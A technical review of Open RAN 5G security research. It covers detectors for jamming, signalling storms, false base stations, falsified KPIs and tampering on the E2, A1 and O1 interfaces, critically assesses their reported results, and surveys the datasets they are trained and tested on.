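A base station constantly adjusts to the channel. When a phone reports good signal quality, the O-DU packs more data into each transmission, and when quality falls, it switches to a slower, more robust format. The format is called the modulation and coding scheme (MCS). In normal operation, adjusting the MCS keeps the block error rate, the share of data blocks that arrive damaged, fairly stable.

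Jamming upsets this balance by adding noise. More blocks arrive damaged, and the base station has to resend them until it has adjusted the MCS. A jammer that switches on and off is more disruptive than a constant one because the base station keeps adjusting too late. *An Open-RAN Testbed for Detecting and Mitigating Radio-Access Anomalies* (Bogucka, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that 95% of packets completed a round trip within 40 milliseconds without jamming, 80 with constant jamming and about 200 with intermittent jamming. Strong jamming can also prevent a receiver from taking measurements, so missing data can be a sign of attack.

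A flood of user data fills the available capacity, which delays other traffic and causes retransmissions. In a signalling storm, devices connect, disconnect or change cells so often that they overload the network's control functions. Byte counts fall because the repeated connection procedures use radio resources for short control exchanges and interrupt the transfer of user data. Error rates rise because many transmissions take place just after a device connects, before the base station has adjusted the device's timing, power, and modulation and coding scheme (MCS).

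### Jamming

Bogucka and colleagues' testbed had one cell, built from commercial base-station software and a programmable radio, with a Samsung phone as the user's device. A Python program replaced the near-real-time RIC. The jamming detector is a simple statistical test rather than machine learning. For each block, the phone sends back an acknowledgement or a failure report. The xApp calculates the error rate over the last N blocks and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. The operator sets this threshold using a recording made without jamming.

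The detection probability was above 50% for both constant and intermittent jamming, with N set to 10,000. Bogucka and colleagues placed the phone at various positions within 15 metres, so this figure covers both strong jamming and weak jamming that hardly affected the connection. They do not report the corresponding false-alarm rate. A longer window makes false alarms rarer but short bursts of jamming harder to detect.

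The evidence for the response is stronger. After an alarm, the xApp instructs the base station to use only the most robust formats for the affected phone. This reduced the 95th-percentile round-trip time to between 53 and 56 milliseconds for both kinds of jamming. It also reduces capacity, because robust formats use more radio resources to carry the same data.

Hoffmann, Kulacz and colleagues (2026), in *Jamming Detection in 5G/6G Networks*, have since moved this xApp to an open-source O-CU and O-DU. They tested it with laboratory equipment that emulates phones and radio channels, and then over the air at POWDER, a shared research facility. The xApp reduced the expected number of retransmission attempts by about 67%. This figure, too, measures the benefit of responding to jamming, not how reliably the xApp detects it.

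*O-RAN-Native Jamming Detection Under Network Heterogeneity* (Gopal, Cintrón and Rouil, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares detectors much more thoroughly. It uses eight recordings from a 5G testbed, about 25 hours in total, with one to three devices in each. The jammer transmitted in bursts of fixed length in six recordings and random length in two.

Gopal and colleagues compared ten learned models with a statistical method that combines three tests. The first flags values far from the recent median, the second flags sudden jumps, and the third flags changes in the number of signal-strength measurements the device took. A count of zero always raises an alarm, because they never observed one in normal operation. The method can run on default settings without labelled data, or researchers can tune it with labelled recordings.

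The learned models were tested in two ways. In one, a model was trained on the first 70% of a recording and tested on the last part of the same recording. In the other, it was trained on seven complete recordings and tested on the eighth. The table gives averages over the eight recordings. Each case is one sample of a device's measurements.

| Method | Training data | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
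|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical, default settings | None | 82.6% | 97.1% | 17.6% |
| Statistical, tuned | Labelled recordings | 93.7% | 99.2% | 4.3% |
| Best classifier | Same recording | 98.4% | 89.0% | 2.2% |
| Best classifier | Seven other recordings | 96.2% | 96.6% | 2.2% |
| Best sequence model | Same recording | 94.0% | 88.3% | 5.9% |
| Best sequence model | Seven other recordings | 95.8% | 95.8% | 5.0% |

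The learned models did much worse than their averages on the most difficult recording, which had bursts of random length. The best classifier found only 29% of the jammed samples and the best sequence model 47%, even though both had trained on an earlier part of that recording. The statistical method found 96% with its default settings. Training on several recordings improved the learned models considerably, so the variety of the training data mattered more than the choice of model.

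Gopal and colleagues argue that a military network should prefer the statistical method at first, because a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm. A commercial operator might well disagree, since the method's default settings flag more than one in six samples taken without jamming. Some of the figures are optimistic. For each test recording, Gopal and colleagues reported whichever learned model scored best on it, a choice an operator could not make in advance. They tuned the statistical method on the available labelled recordings, apparently including the ones used to test it. The statistical method also compares each sample with those before and after it, so a live version would have to wait for later samples or use a different window.

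### Floods, storms and forged messages

Researchers have been using O-RAN to detect attacks by connected devices at an early stage since at least 2023, when Xavier and colleagues presented a detector at the ICC conference. *Det-RAN* (Scalingi, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) looks for attacks that exploit the lack of integrity protection in RRC, including attempts to disconnect a chosen phone. It analyses the signal that carries the messages, whereas 5G-Spector checks the messages themselves. *ARGOS* (Dimou and Noubir, 2025) describes *Det-RAN* as working at the O-DU on raw radio samples and channel estimates.

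According to IMDEA Networks, the Spanish research institute where Scalingi worked, *Det-RAN* predicted attacks with over 85% accuracy in emulated scenarios absent from its training data. This is lower than the 99% common in other papers, but new scenarios are a harder test than new samples from familiar ones. A prototype connected to a large channel emulator then met a 2-millisecond time limit. The near-real-time RIC is too slow for that, so such a detector has to run at the base station.

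For signalling storms, Bogucka and colleagues used a simpler radio measurement. The timing advance is a correction for the time a signal takes to travel between the device and the base station, so it roughly indicates distance. Their xApp is meant for networks of stationary devices such as sensors. It learns how many connection requests normally come from each timing-advance value, and calculates how many standard deviations the latest count lies above the mean:

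z = (current count − mean count) / standard deviation

If z exceeds a threshold, the xApp rejects further requests from that distance. An earlier simulation had 100 devices and five attackers, but the 2025 testbed used two phones, one legitimate and one hostile. The xApp learned from one hour of normal requests, and each threshold was then tested in a separate hour with 15 storms. At a threshold of 1, the xApp detected about 68% of attacks with a false-alarm probability below 0.5%.

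Bogucka and colleagues consider this adequate because, unlike rejecting a legitimate sensor, a weak storm does no harm. The main difficulty is that a timing-advance value does not reliably identify one device. In their data, a single phone that never moved had three different values within an hour. In a crowded cell, many devices would share each value, so blocking a value would cut off legitimate devices along with the attacker.

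Researchers at University College Dublin have compared radio data at the O-DU with network traffic at the O-CU. *Silent Signals, Loud Threats* (2025), by Civciss, Ravihansa and colleagues, proposes using a dApp to detect attacks from radio signals. The university's NetsLab lists the paper among the publications based on its dataset of flooding attacks. Fard and colleagues later used this dataset to test seven types of model. In all seven, radio data from the O-DU separated attacks from normal traffic at least as well as flow records from the O-CU.

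The laboratory extended the comparison to signalling storms in 2026. In *RadioShield*, Abed Zadeh, Siniarski and colleagues reviewed eight earlier lines of work on storms and found none that used radio-level features. Their testbed had one O-CU, two O-DUs, two O-RUs and three laptops with 5G modems. In one 30-minute scenario, the laptops repeatedly disconnected and reconnected. In the other, one O-DU repeatedly became unavailable, so every device had to move to the other cell at once. An attacker would need access to the infrastructure to cause the second kind of storm, although a train carrying many phones can have a similar effect.

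The dApp used 24 radio measurements per second from the O-DU. For comparison, the researchers captured packets at the O-CU and summarised each half-second in 22 features, such as the number of packets of each protocol. XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, performed best in both cases. It distinguished storms from normal traffic with 99.4% accuracy using radio data and 97.9% using packets.

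The gap was much larger when the model also had to identify the type of storm, with accuracy of 99.5% using radio data and 55.7% using packets. Abed Zadeh and colleagues conclude that the two storms look the same in the upper layers, where both appear as a surge of signalling. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that recognised normal traffic and guessed between the two storms would have an average recall of about 67% over the three classes. The packet model's average recall was 34%, no better than chance, so it had also lost the two-class model's ability to recognise normal traffic. A fault in the labels or data preparation seems more likely, and until someone finds the cause, the comparison is weak evidence against packet inspection.

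The radio results also need caution. Abed Zadeh and colleagues do not state how they split the samples between training and testing. Neighbouring seconds of a 30-minute recording are very similar, so a random split would make the test too easy. Because there were only three devices, the model may also have learned how these particular laptops behaved.

The claim of earlier detection rests on the model's decision time, which is measured in microseconds. But each radio sample summarises a full second, so in practice the delay depends mostly on waiting for data. The packet windows were shorter, and the experiment did not measure which detector would raise an alarm sooner. XGBoost used less memory on the dApp's radio data than on packet data, but about three times as much energy per decision.

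A detector could be too slow to be useful against storms. Rouili, Xiao and colleagues explain in *RAID* that a burst of connection requests can rapidly saturate the O-CU. A phone waits only a short time for a reply, and its connection fails if the O-CU is too busy to send one. A detector that needs a second of measurements would raise its alarm after many phones had failed to connect. Rouili and colleagues therefore propose detecting storms inside the network.

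### False base stations

A false base station can make a phone fall back from 5G to LTE, where the phone may transmit its permanent identity without encryption. Nearby phones measure the false station's signal along with the signals of real cells. Dimou and Noubir built *ARGOS*, an xApp that looks for anomalies in these measurements.

Every second, *ARGOS* records which known cells a phone can receive, and the strength, quality and signal-to-interference ratio of each. In a given place, certain cells normally appear together at typical strengths. A false station adds a cell that does not fit this pattern. If it copies the identifier of a real cell, the pattern of strengths should still be wrong, because the false station transmits from a different place. The best of the four models Dimou and Noubir tried was a variational autoencoder. It represents each input as a range of possibilities instead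 of a single point, which makes it less likely to memorise its training data.

The measurements come from real networks, which is rare in this field. Over three months in 2025, Dimou and Noubir carried four commercial phones, connected to two operators, through ten urban areas in Boston and San Francisco, collecting 22,626 seconds (a little over six hours) of data. They also built a small laboratory network with one phone, but used it only to confirm that the attack works. For legal and ethical reasons, they never tested the detector against a false base station.

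To simulate a rogue cell, Dimou and Noubir removed one real cell from the training data and put it back in the test data as the rogue, under either its own identifier or another cell's. The variational autoencoder then achieved 99.5% accuracy, 99.5% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.6%. They report the model's precision as both 96.7% and 97.7%, but only the lower figure is consistent with their F1 score of 98.1%.

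These results depend on how Dimou and Noubir labelled the data. Each second of data counted as an attack only if the "rogue" cell appeared in it at least three times, so seconds with one or two appearances counted as normal. They also tried minimums of two and four, and chose three because it gave the best results. With a minimum of two, the detector raised no false alarms but missed more attacks. With four, it found every attack but raised more false alarms. Changing the minimum changes which seconds count as attacks, so the 99.5% figure comes from the most favourable of three versions of the test.

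A false-positive rate of 0.6% per second would mean about 22 wrongly flagged seconds per hour for each phone, although an operator could require several flagged seconds in a row before raising an alarm.

Because the attacker is a real cell, the test measures whether *ARGOS* flags a genuine cell that it has not seen before, and an operator that switches on a new cell would produce the same anomaly. Dimou and Noubir try to address this by retraining the model every 10 seconds on new legitimate data. This requires knowing which data are legitimate, because the model would otherwise learn to treat an undetected false station as normal. When the "rogue" cell keeps its own identifier, an operator could also find it without machine learning, by comparing the reports with a list of its own cells.

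The largest obstacle to using *ARGOS* is access to data. Some of its measurements come from the phone's ordinary reports to the network, which are often sparse because operators configure phones to send them only when certain events occur. The more frequent measurements come from modem logs, which Dimou and Noubir read with diagnostic software on modified phones. Phones never send these logs to the base station, so an xApp could not reproduce the tested system in a live network until phones and standards change. Dimou and Noubir call for O-RAN to include the logs.

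Detection on the phone avoids this obstacle, and is the approach taken by CellGuard, a project at the German university TU Darmstadt. Its developers point out that a perfect false base station would be indistinguishable from a real one, and that detection works because attackers find it hard to build a perfect one.

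## How is tampering on the E2, A1 and O1 interfaces detected?

An attacker who can reach the links between base stations and their controllers, or who controls a component at one end, can tamper with traffic without using a radio. The attacker can put false figures into a valid message, send messages that break the protocol's rules, or delay and drop traffic without reading it. False figures look normal unless other data contradict them. Protocol violations are visible in the message itself or in the few messages around it, and delay and loss are visible in the timing of the traffic. Researchers have built different detectors for these cases, and most of them protect E2.

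### False measurements in valid messages

*KPI Poisoning* (Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the harm of false KPIs with an xApp that allocates radio capacity in proportion to throughput. Suppose one block of capacity carries 2 megabits per second. If a false report understates a phone's throughput by 6 megabits per second, the xApp gives the phone three blocks it does not need.

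The researchers reviewed six uses of the near-real-time RIC and judged that false KPIs could do the most harm to traffic steering and energy saving. Phones could be connected to the wrong cells, or the network could switch off a cell that people were using. The researchers did not test these ratings by feeding false KPIs to a working xApp and measuring the damage.

To test detection, the researchers ran a commercial emulator with 50 devices and three base stations for three hours. Half the devices used a network slice for fast data, and the other half used one for reliable communication with little delay. Every second, the emulator recorded six KPIs for each connected device: throughput, radio blocks in use and packets per second, each for uplink and downlink. To simulate tampering, the researchers replaced the KPIs of randomly chosen devices during random periods with values from a normal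 distribution whose mean and covariance were 1.2 to 1.5 times the device's own.

The detector is an LSTM that classifies a sequence of reports from one device as genuine or poisoned. It is a supervised classifier trained on labelled examples of both, although the paper describes the method as anomaly detection. The system tags each message before any xApp uses it and leaves the response to the xApps.

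The LSTM detected between 62% and 99% of the poisoned sequences, depending on the scaling factor and the number of reports in a sequence. Processing took 40 to 50 milliseconds, which is short enough for a control loop that runs once per second but too long for the RIC's fastest loops, which run every 10 milliseconds.

### Why small changes and short sequences are hardest

An invented example shows why the results varied so much. Suppose a device's genuine throughput averages 10 megabits per second, with a standard deviation of 4. Scaling the mean by a factor a moves it by (a − 1) × 10. The average of n independent reports has a standard deviation of 4/√n, so the shift grows relative to the normal variation as n increases:

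shift in standard deviations = (a − 1) × 10 × √n / 4

| Scaling factor | False mean | Shift seen in 1 report | Shift seen in 10 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 1.25 | 4.0 |

A single report of 12 megabits per second is not unusual for this device, and a detector that flagged it would also flag many genuine reports. Ten reports averaging 15 would be very unusual. Real reports taken a second apart are not independent, so a longer sequence helps less than the formula predicts, but an LSTM can also use changes over time and the relationships between KPIs.

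In the experiment, longer sequences also raised the detection rate and lowered the false-positive rate, while smaller scaling factors made both worse. Alimohammadi and colleagues point out that smaller changes would probably also do less harm. This is plausible, but without measuring the harm, nobody can tell whether the changes the detector missed were small enough to ignore.

Longer sequences also take longer to collect. At one report per second, ten reports take about ten seconds, which the processing time of 40 to 50 milliseconds does not include. An xApp might therefore act on several false reports before the sequence contains enough of them to raise an alarm.

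The tampering was random, not designed to make an xApp reach a particular decision or to escape the detector. Designed tampering is a harder problem, covered in a later section. Random changes are common in this research. An earlier study by Groen and colleagues, which used autoencoders to protect a network-slicing xApp, also represented tampering by adding random noise to the KPIs.

The LSTM's inputs also cast doubt on its results. Besides the six KPIs, it received the time of each report and the device's identifier. Because the tampering affected particular devices in particular periods, a model could learn which devices were poisoned and when, instead of what false KPIs look like. This would inflate the results if the training and test data contained reports from the same poisoned periods, and the researchers do not state how they divided the data.

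### The detector as an xApp

Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework*, implemented the detector as an xApp on FlexRIC, an open-source near-real-time RIC. They used the same kind of emulated network and tampering, but fixed the sequence length at ten reports. They trained the LSTM on 80% of a recorded dataset, then injected false values into a live KPI stream from the emulator.

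| Scaling factor | Poisoned records detected | Genuine records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 98.29% | 0.01% |
| 1.3 | 97.99% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 99.40% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 99.00% | 0.01% |

With ten reports per sequence, the scaling factor made little difference. The type of neural network also mattered little. A Transformer, a convolutional network and a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) each detected more than 97.9% of poisoned records. The convolutional network was three times as fast as the LSTM but produced more false alarms.

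Fifty devices reporting every second produce 180,000 records an hour, so a false-positive rate of 0.01% means about 18 false alarms an hour. The system discards flagged records automatically, so each false alarm loses one measurement. That many false alarms would be a burden if a person had to investigate each one, or if the operator chose a stricter response. For example, the framework also allows the RIC to disconnect an E2 node whose reports deviate greatly.

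The detector stores accepted records in a database that other xApps read. Checking one second of reports took about 7 milliseconds for 50 devices and 74 milliseconds for 500, and the researchers expect the time to keep growing roughly in proportion to the number of devices. An operator can let especially urgent xApps bypass the database, but those xApps then use unchecked KPIs.

These figures come from easier conditions than a live network's, because the emulator did not model fading, noise or interference on the radio channel. Genuine KPIs therefore probably varied less than they do in practice. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar but legitimate conditions could cause false alarms, and that the LSTM might miss gradual poisoning. The live test shows that the detector is fast enough to run on a RIC, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy because the training and test data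 came from the same kind of emulation.

### Comparing a cell with its neighbours

A device's own history and the KPIs of other cells can both provide evidence against a false report. *Rogue Cell* considers a network shared by several operators, in which one operator's cell reports false KPIs to attract more devices. The motive may be financial, since operators can be paid according to how many devices they serve. In a simulated network connected to the O-RAN Software Community's RIC, the malicious cell attracted 248.5% more devices than it would have with honest reports.

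The paper's detector, MARRS, first uses an LSTM autoencoder to compress each cell's recent KPIs into a short summary. It then combines this summary with those of all the other cells, and another autoencoder tries to reconstruct the cell's original KPIs from the combination. If the reconstruction error is large, MARRS marks the cell's reports as untrusted. A report may look plausible on its own but fit badly with neighbouring cells' reports, for example if it implies good service while many devices nearby are competing for capacity.

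MARRS classified reports with 99.2% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.978. It needed examples of the attack only to set its threshold, whereas the LSTM classifier in *KPI Poisoning* was trained on the same type of tampering it had to detect. The MARRS results come from a simulation in which the false KPIs targeted the traffic-steering model, not MARRS. Only one cell was malicious, so the results do not show how well MARRS's comparison works when several cells send unreliable data.

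### Rules for the E2 protocol

Some tampering breaks rules in the specifications. On E2, a node first sends a setup request that describes its functions. The RIC then subscribes to specific reports, the node confirms, and the reports begin. A report sent without a subscription is out of order, whatever figures it contains. A state machine can detect such a report by tracking each connection's stage and the messages allowed at that stage.

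According to Alimohammadi and colleagues, *Anomaly Detection for Mitigating xApp and E2 Interface Threats* (Hung, Tseng and Cheng, 2025) models E2 exchanges as state machines and uses fuzzing, which means feeding software malformed or unexpected inputs, to check message syntax and the state of each exchange. A state machine is a sensible choice for checking message order, because an engineer can write down exactly the rules that a learned model could at best approximate.

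A complete set of rules for message formats is harder to write. A rule protects a field only if it defines the permitted values tightly enough, so any gap remains until someone adds or corrects a rule.

The multi-layer framework uses a simpler kind of rule. Its E2 inspector searches each incoming message for byte patterns, called signatures, that are associated with known attacks. It does this before the RIC decodes the message, which saves time and lets the RIC discard a harmful message before its contents reach other software.

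In the test, two of four emulated E2 nodes were malicious, and half of their messages contained signatures from a set of 100 known attacks. The inspector detected all of these messages, as expected, because it already held the same 100 signatures. The test therefore mainly measured speed. Inspecting a KPI report took 0.13 milliseconds on average and at most 0.68. Setup requests are much larger, at about 25 kilobytes, and took 17 milliseconds on average, but nodes send them only when they connect.

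Alimohammadi and colleagues recognise that signatures cannot identify new attacks or sufficiently altered versions of old ones. They suggest adding language models or a search for messages with similar meanings. These methods would need decoded messages and take longer, so the inspector could remain as a quick first filter.

A modified xApp can send harmful commands over E2 in valid messages, so the framework's third component checks the xApp's code. The RIC periodically sends the xApp a random number. The xApp combines this number with the contents of its memory and calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint. The RIC performs the same calculation on a trusted copy. If the two hashes differ, the code has changed.

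This check detected every modification in the experiments. It took about 6 milliseconds for an 8.5-megabyte xApp, except the first time, when it was slower because it had to load the trusted copy from disk. The check assumes that the part of the xApp that calculates the hash has not been tampered with. It also only verifies that the code has not changed, so an xApp that was malicious when the operator installed it would pass.

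Rules are enough when someone can specify in advance what is correct, such as the message order, field formats or unmodified code, or what a known attack looks like. Their alarms are also easier to explain. Machine learning becomes useful when the tampered value is within the allowed range. For example, a throughput of 12 megabits per second breaks no rule and looks suspicious only when compared with the device's history, its other KPIs or the surrounding cells. A RIC exposed to both problems needs both kinds of detector, because a state machine would accept a well-formed false KPI and an LSTM trained on KPIs would miss a message sent out of order.

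### Delay and loss on several interfaces

An attacker can also disrupt A1 or E2 without altering a message. Delayed or lost packets on one interface may affect others. For example, delay in the control traffic between the O-DU and O-CU can disconnect phones, which reduces the flow of user data. A detector that monitors each interface separately would report the delay and the drop in user data as unrelated problems.

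*DAST* addresses this with a sequence of language models and vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. It works in three steps:

1. The system draws the delay, loss and throughput of each interface as line plots, stacked on a common time axis. A vision-language model describes each plot in words, for example as steady for 70 seconds and then irregular.
2. A language model compares the descriptions with a text on how O-RAN interfaces normally behave. User traffic between the O-DU and O-CU is heavy and irregular, for example, while control traffic is light and needs high reliability. The model gives each measurement a suspicion score.
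3. For measurements that score above 0.9, the system draws heatmaps. A vision-language model uses them to determine when the anomaly began and ended, and adds an explanation and a rough rating of its impact.

One open-weight model with 35 billion parameters performed all three steps without any training on O-RAN data. An operator who changes vendors would edit the text describing the interfaces instead of collecting new training data. The system analyses about 200 seconds of data at a time, so it suits the non-real-time RIC.

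The developers tested DAST on an open-source testbed with two 5G modems, using traffic patterns recorded in a commercial network. They added delays of 10 milliseconds to 5 seconds, or packet loss of 25% to 89%, to one interface at a time. This produced 354 recordings of about three minutes each, including a few without any attack. Because the model's answers vary, they analysed every recording three times, giving 1,062 evaluations.

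A detection counted only if it covered at least 70% of the attack period and did not exceed it by more than 30%. By this measure, DAST had an F1 score of 0.911, which fell to 0.652 without the text about O-RAN interfaces. The best of four other methods, a general-purpose system of several cooperating models, scored 0.500. MSCRED, a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal data, scored 0.247.

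| Interface attacked | Recordings | Attacks detected | F1, strict overlap | F1, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 45 | 88.9% | 0.941 | 0.924 |
| E2 | 139 | 87.5% | 0.933 | 0.912 |
| F1, user data | 124 | 82.8% | 0.905 | 0.901 |
| F1, control messages | 27 | 67.9% | 0.808 | 0.822 |

Control messages on F1 are infrequent, so there is little data in which to detect an anomaly. The measure in the last column gives credit for partly correct time intervals, which reduces DAST's lead over the other methods. On E2, the vision-language method TAMA scored 0.868 by this measure, close to DAST's 0.912. Much of the difference under the strict rule therefore came from how precisely each method located the attack, rather than whether it detected one. The comparison omits SpotLight, an anomaly detector designed for Open RAN that *DAST* cites as related work.

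DAST did less well on normal traffic, raising a false alarm in 9 of 57 evaluations (15.8%). These evaluations came from only 19 recordings, each analysed three times, so the true rate is quite uncertain. If the 15.8% rate held in practice, a system analysing consecutive 200-second windows would produce about 68 false alarms a day. The developers consider this rate acceptable for a tool that reports possible problems to people or other software but does not act on the network itself.

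The overall F1 score of 0.911 hardly reflects these false alarms, because only about 5% of the evaluations were normal. If half had been normal and the error rates had stayed the same, the F1 score would have been about 0.84. In a real network, the share of normal traffic would be far higher than half.

### Tracing a degradation to its source

After a detector raises an alarm, staff still need to find out where the problem began. Salvat Lozano and colleagues built C-RE-ACT for this stage. The system compares measurements from before and during the incident, estimates which ones influence the others, and recommends further checks.

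The result is a graph in which each measurement is a point and each link has a strength between 0 and 1. An extra point represents the incident, with a value of 0 before the alarm and 1 afterwards. The length of a link is 1 minus its strength, and C-RE-ACT ranks the measurements by their shortest path from the incident. For example, a measurement with a direct link of strength 0.9 is at a distance of 0.1, so it ranks above one that can be reached only through two links of strengths 0.8 and 0.7, which is at a distance of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

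A language model then queries the graph and writes a report. Language models handle such graphs poorly as plain text. The one that answers these queries got only 38% of questions about a whole graph right from text. This rose to 92% when the researchers trained a small additional network to encode the graph for it. Accuracy fell to 74% when they shuffled the measurement names, which suggests that the model partly recognised familiar combinations of names instead of following the links.

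The researchers recorded 280 incidents on a testbed shared with DAST, 70 for each of A1, E2 and the two parts of F1. The measurement that the attack directly changed ranked first in 90% of incidents and in the top three in 97%. The final reports named the correct interface in 96% of incidents and correctly distinguished delay from loss in 90%.

The reports identified the interface in all 70 incidents on A1 and in 67 of 70 on E2, but only 19 of the 30 E2 delay incidents were classified correctly. In the other 11, the report named E2 delay as the cause, but the step that converts the text into a fixed category returned "unknown". Loss of control messages on F1 was difficult to diagnose because the link carried only about one packet per second, and the weaker attacks removed just 7 to 23 packets in total.

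The researchers automatically checked the language model's reports against the graphs and found that 81% contained no errors about the measurements they cited. Only 64% were also correct about every affected interface and component. The graphs are less stable than the rankings. When the researchers split the calculations for an incident in half, the two graphs typically shared 68% of their links, so an analyst should treat individual links as tentative.

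All these figures assume perfect detection. Salvat Lozano and colleagues gave C-RE-ACT the exact start and end of each attack, which determine the values of the incident point in the graph. A real detector would often be late or imprecise, and sometimes wrong. DAST missed or badly located about 16% of the attacks in its test, and no experiment has shown what C-RE-ACT reports after a false alarm. The 280 incidents also did not include ordinary congestion or configuration errors. The analysis takes about two and a half minutes, which is reasonable for helping an engineer but too slow for an automatic response on the near-real-time RIC.

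### False policies on A1

The A1 results from DAST and C-RE-ACT concern only delayed and lost packets. Neither experiment altered a policy or the supplementary information that A1 carries, so neither shows whether a detector would notice a false policy that arrived on time. For example, delay, loss and throughput on A1 might all look normal when a policy makes xApps favour one group of phones. The effects would appear later, in the KPIs of the phones that lost service.

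Fixed rules could reject a policy with an invalid format or a value outside the operator's limits, but they would not detect a permitted policy that was wrong for the circumstances. Detecting that would require some knowledge of what the operator intended, or comparing the policy with network conditions.

Another approach is to verify the software that writes the policies. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026) proposes checking the integrity of rApps and xApps while they run, and argues that current specifications lack such a check. The check could reveal that someone had modified a legitimate rApp. However, an unmodified rApp can still be malicious, or produce a harmful policy if it receives false data.

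### O1 as a data source and as a target

Research on detection often mentions O1, but usually as a source of data rather than a target of attack. DAST, for instance, is proposed as an rApp that would receive measurements from the other interfaces through O1. In the experiments, however, the measurements came from probes on A1, E2 and F1, and only those interfaces were attacked. The results therefore provide no evidence about detecting an attack on O1.

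An attacker could also target O1, changing a configuration setting to weaken a component's security or degrade its service. Falsifying counters or suppressing alarms could hide an attack elsewhere, including from any detector that relies on O1 data. C-RE-ACT's design does not cover this case because it assumes that attackers cannot tamper with the monitoring system.

A search for papers published since 2025 found no detector evaluated against attacks on O1. The search could have missed some papers, and unpublished or commercial systems may exist. Villa and colleagues noted a similar lack of experiments on the SMO, which is at the upper end of O1.

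The closest work, *Closing the Visibility Gap* (2025), concerns the open fronthaul rather than E2, A1 or O1. It describes a monitoring system for radio units (O-RUs) in networks where several parties share equipment. An isolated recorder logs the configuration and control commands that reach an O-RU over the fronthaul. It signs the log using a security chip and sends it to the SMO level, where each party can compare the commands with its own policies. A party that finds a command that disabled encryption, for example, can have the sender's access revoked.

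Some of these commands use NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network equipment. O1 also uses it, so a similar log might well be possible there. The log would provide reliable evidence of who changed which setting, and simple rules could detect forbidden changes. It would be less helpful with a setting that is permitted but harmful, such as a transmission power too low for a particular cell. It would also not establish whether the performance counters sent in the other direction were accurate.

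## What data are the detectors trained and tested on?

Most public data on attacks in Open RAN networks come from research laboratories. A group builds a small 5G network, connects a few devices, carries out its own attacks and publishes the measurements. The radio link, the normal traffic and the attack can each be real or artificial, and datasets described as "real" are often real in only one or two of these respects. For example, a commercial modem may send script-generated traffic over a real radio channel, or a software phone on an emulator may replay a real subscriber's activity.

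### Server attacks carried over a 5G connection

NetsLab at University College Dublin released the NetsLab-5GORAN-IDD dataset in May 2025. It comes from a physical testbed running OpenAirInterface, open-source software for base stations and core networks. Each run produced packet captures from the O-CU and once-per-second radio measurements from the O-DU. The packets were condensed into flow records, which give the duration, size and protocol of each connection. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a survey, puts the total at about 28 million packets, 1.72 million flows and 45,000 radio records. At one record per second, the radio data cover at most 12.5 hours.

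Fard and colleagues used the 42 runs for which both streams exist. Ten contain normal traffic, and the other 32 contain five families of attack: denial of service from one device (DoS) or several (DDoS), scans, password guessing and attacks on web applications. Ten normal runs are too few to measure false alarms well. Each test set held about 15% of the runs, including only one normal run. The share of normal runs with a false alarm could only be 0% or 100%, so they did not report it.

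According to NetsLab, the denial-of-service attacks target an edge server in the O-Cloud. The server would receive much the same traffic if the attacker used Wi-Fi. The dataset is therefore useful for testing whether radio measurements reveal a misbehaving phone, but it contains no attack on an O-RAN interface, a RIC or an xApp.

The OpenIreland dataset also contains attacks on servers, and it includes moving users. *Performance measurement dataset for open RAN with user mobility and security threats* (Xavier, Dzaferagic and colleagues, 2024) describes radio KPIs for four kinds of normal traffic (web browsing, voice calls, video streaming and sensors) and three denial-of-service tools. The users are static, on foot, or in a car, bus or train. A moving user's signal rises and falls, and a detector trained only on stationary phones might mistake these changes for an attack. The entry for the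 data files, Xavier's *RAN Performance measurements for security threats* (2024), mentions a single base station in the testbed, so the train scenario presumably imitates a moving phone's radio conditions and does not come from an actual train journey.

*NCSRD-DS-5GDDoS* (2024) has more devices, with nine connected to three cells. They include phones, small computers with 5G modems, industrial routers and a mobile hotspot. Five of them carry out five kinds of flood attack, while the benign users stream YouTube and Skype. The cells, devices and attacks match those in the data Chatzimiltis and colleagues used to train their LSTM. The base stations and core network come from one company, Amarisoft, so this is 5G data but not multi-vendor Open RAN data. The files also identify each device, and anyone training a model needs to remove these identifiers, or the model could learn which five devices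 attack.

The attacks can be artificial too. Genesys Lab's *Dataset for Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Open RAN* replays real users' traffic on the emulator Colosseum and records KPIs for each device every 250 milliseconds. Of its 131,235 attack samples, 109,157 (83%) come from one simulated attack that congests the network while imitating the timing of normal traffic. The researchers produced these samples by applying a fixed formula to the normal recordings, so a model could score well by learning the formula. Only 565 samples come from a recorded flood, equivalent to less than two and a half minutes of data from one device.

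Two other datasets contain packets and flows but no radio measurements. *Cyberattacks on O-RAN 5G Testbed Dataset*, by Liatifis, Pliatsios and colleagues, covers seven kinds of scan and flood, recorded in a network where a small operator extends a larger one's coverage. The same project's *VR Video Streaming & iPerf3 on O-RAN 5G Testbed Dataset* includes measurements sent over E2, but its description mentions no attacks. These recordings come from different experiments, so researchers cannot combine them to see how the attacks affected the E2 measurements. The second packet-and-flow dataset, *5G-NIDD* (2022), from the University of Oulu, is larger, with about 1.22 million flows and eight kinds of attack. It comes from a "non-standalone" network, in which 5G radio works alongside a 4G network, and is not an Open RAN dataset.

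### Attacks on the radio network's own procedures

Fewer datasets contain attacks on the connection between the phone and the network. Netslab's *RRC Signalling Storm Dataset* accompanies the *RadioShield* experiments and contains the two kinds of storm used in them, along with normal traffic. The testbed's three laptops with 5G modems are a small sample for studying storms, which could involve thousands of devices in a real network. The group is extending the testbed to more than 20 devices and plans to record busy but legitimate periods, which would be particularly valuable because a detector has to distinguish storms from heavy legitimate traffic.

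The data that Wen and colleagues released with 6G-XSec consist of RRC and NAS messages instead of measurements. The normal traffic comes from real and emulated phones and totals only 2.5 megabytes. Wen and colleagues ran the attacks only on the emulator to avoid affecting real devices.

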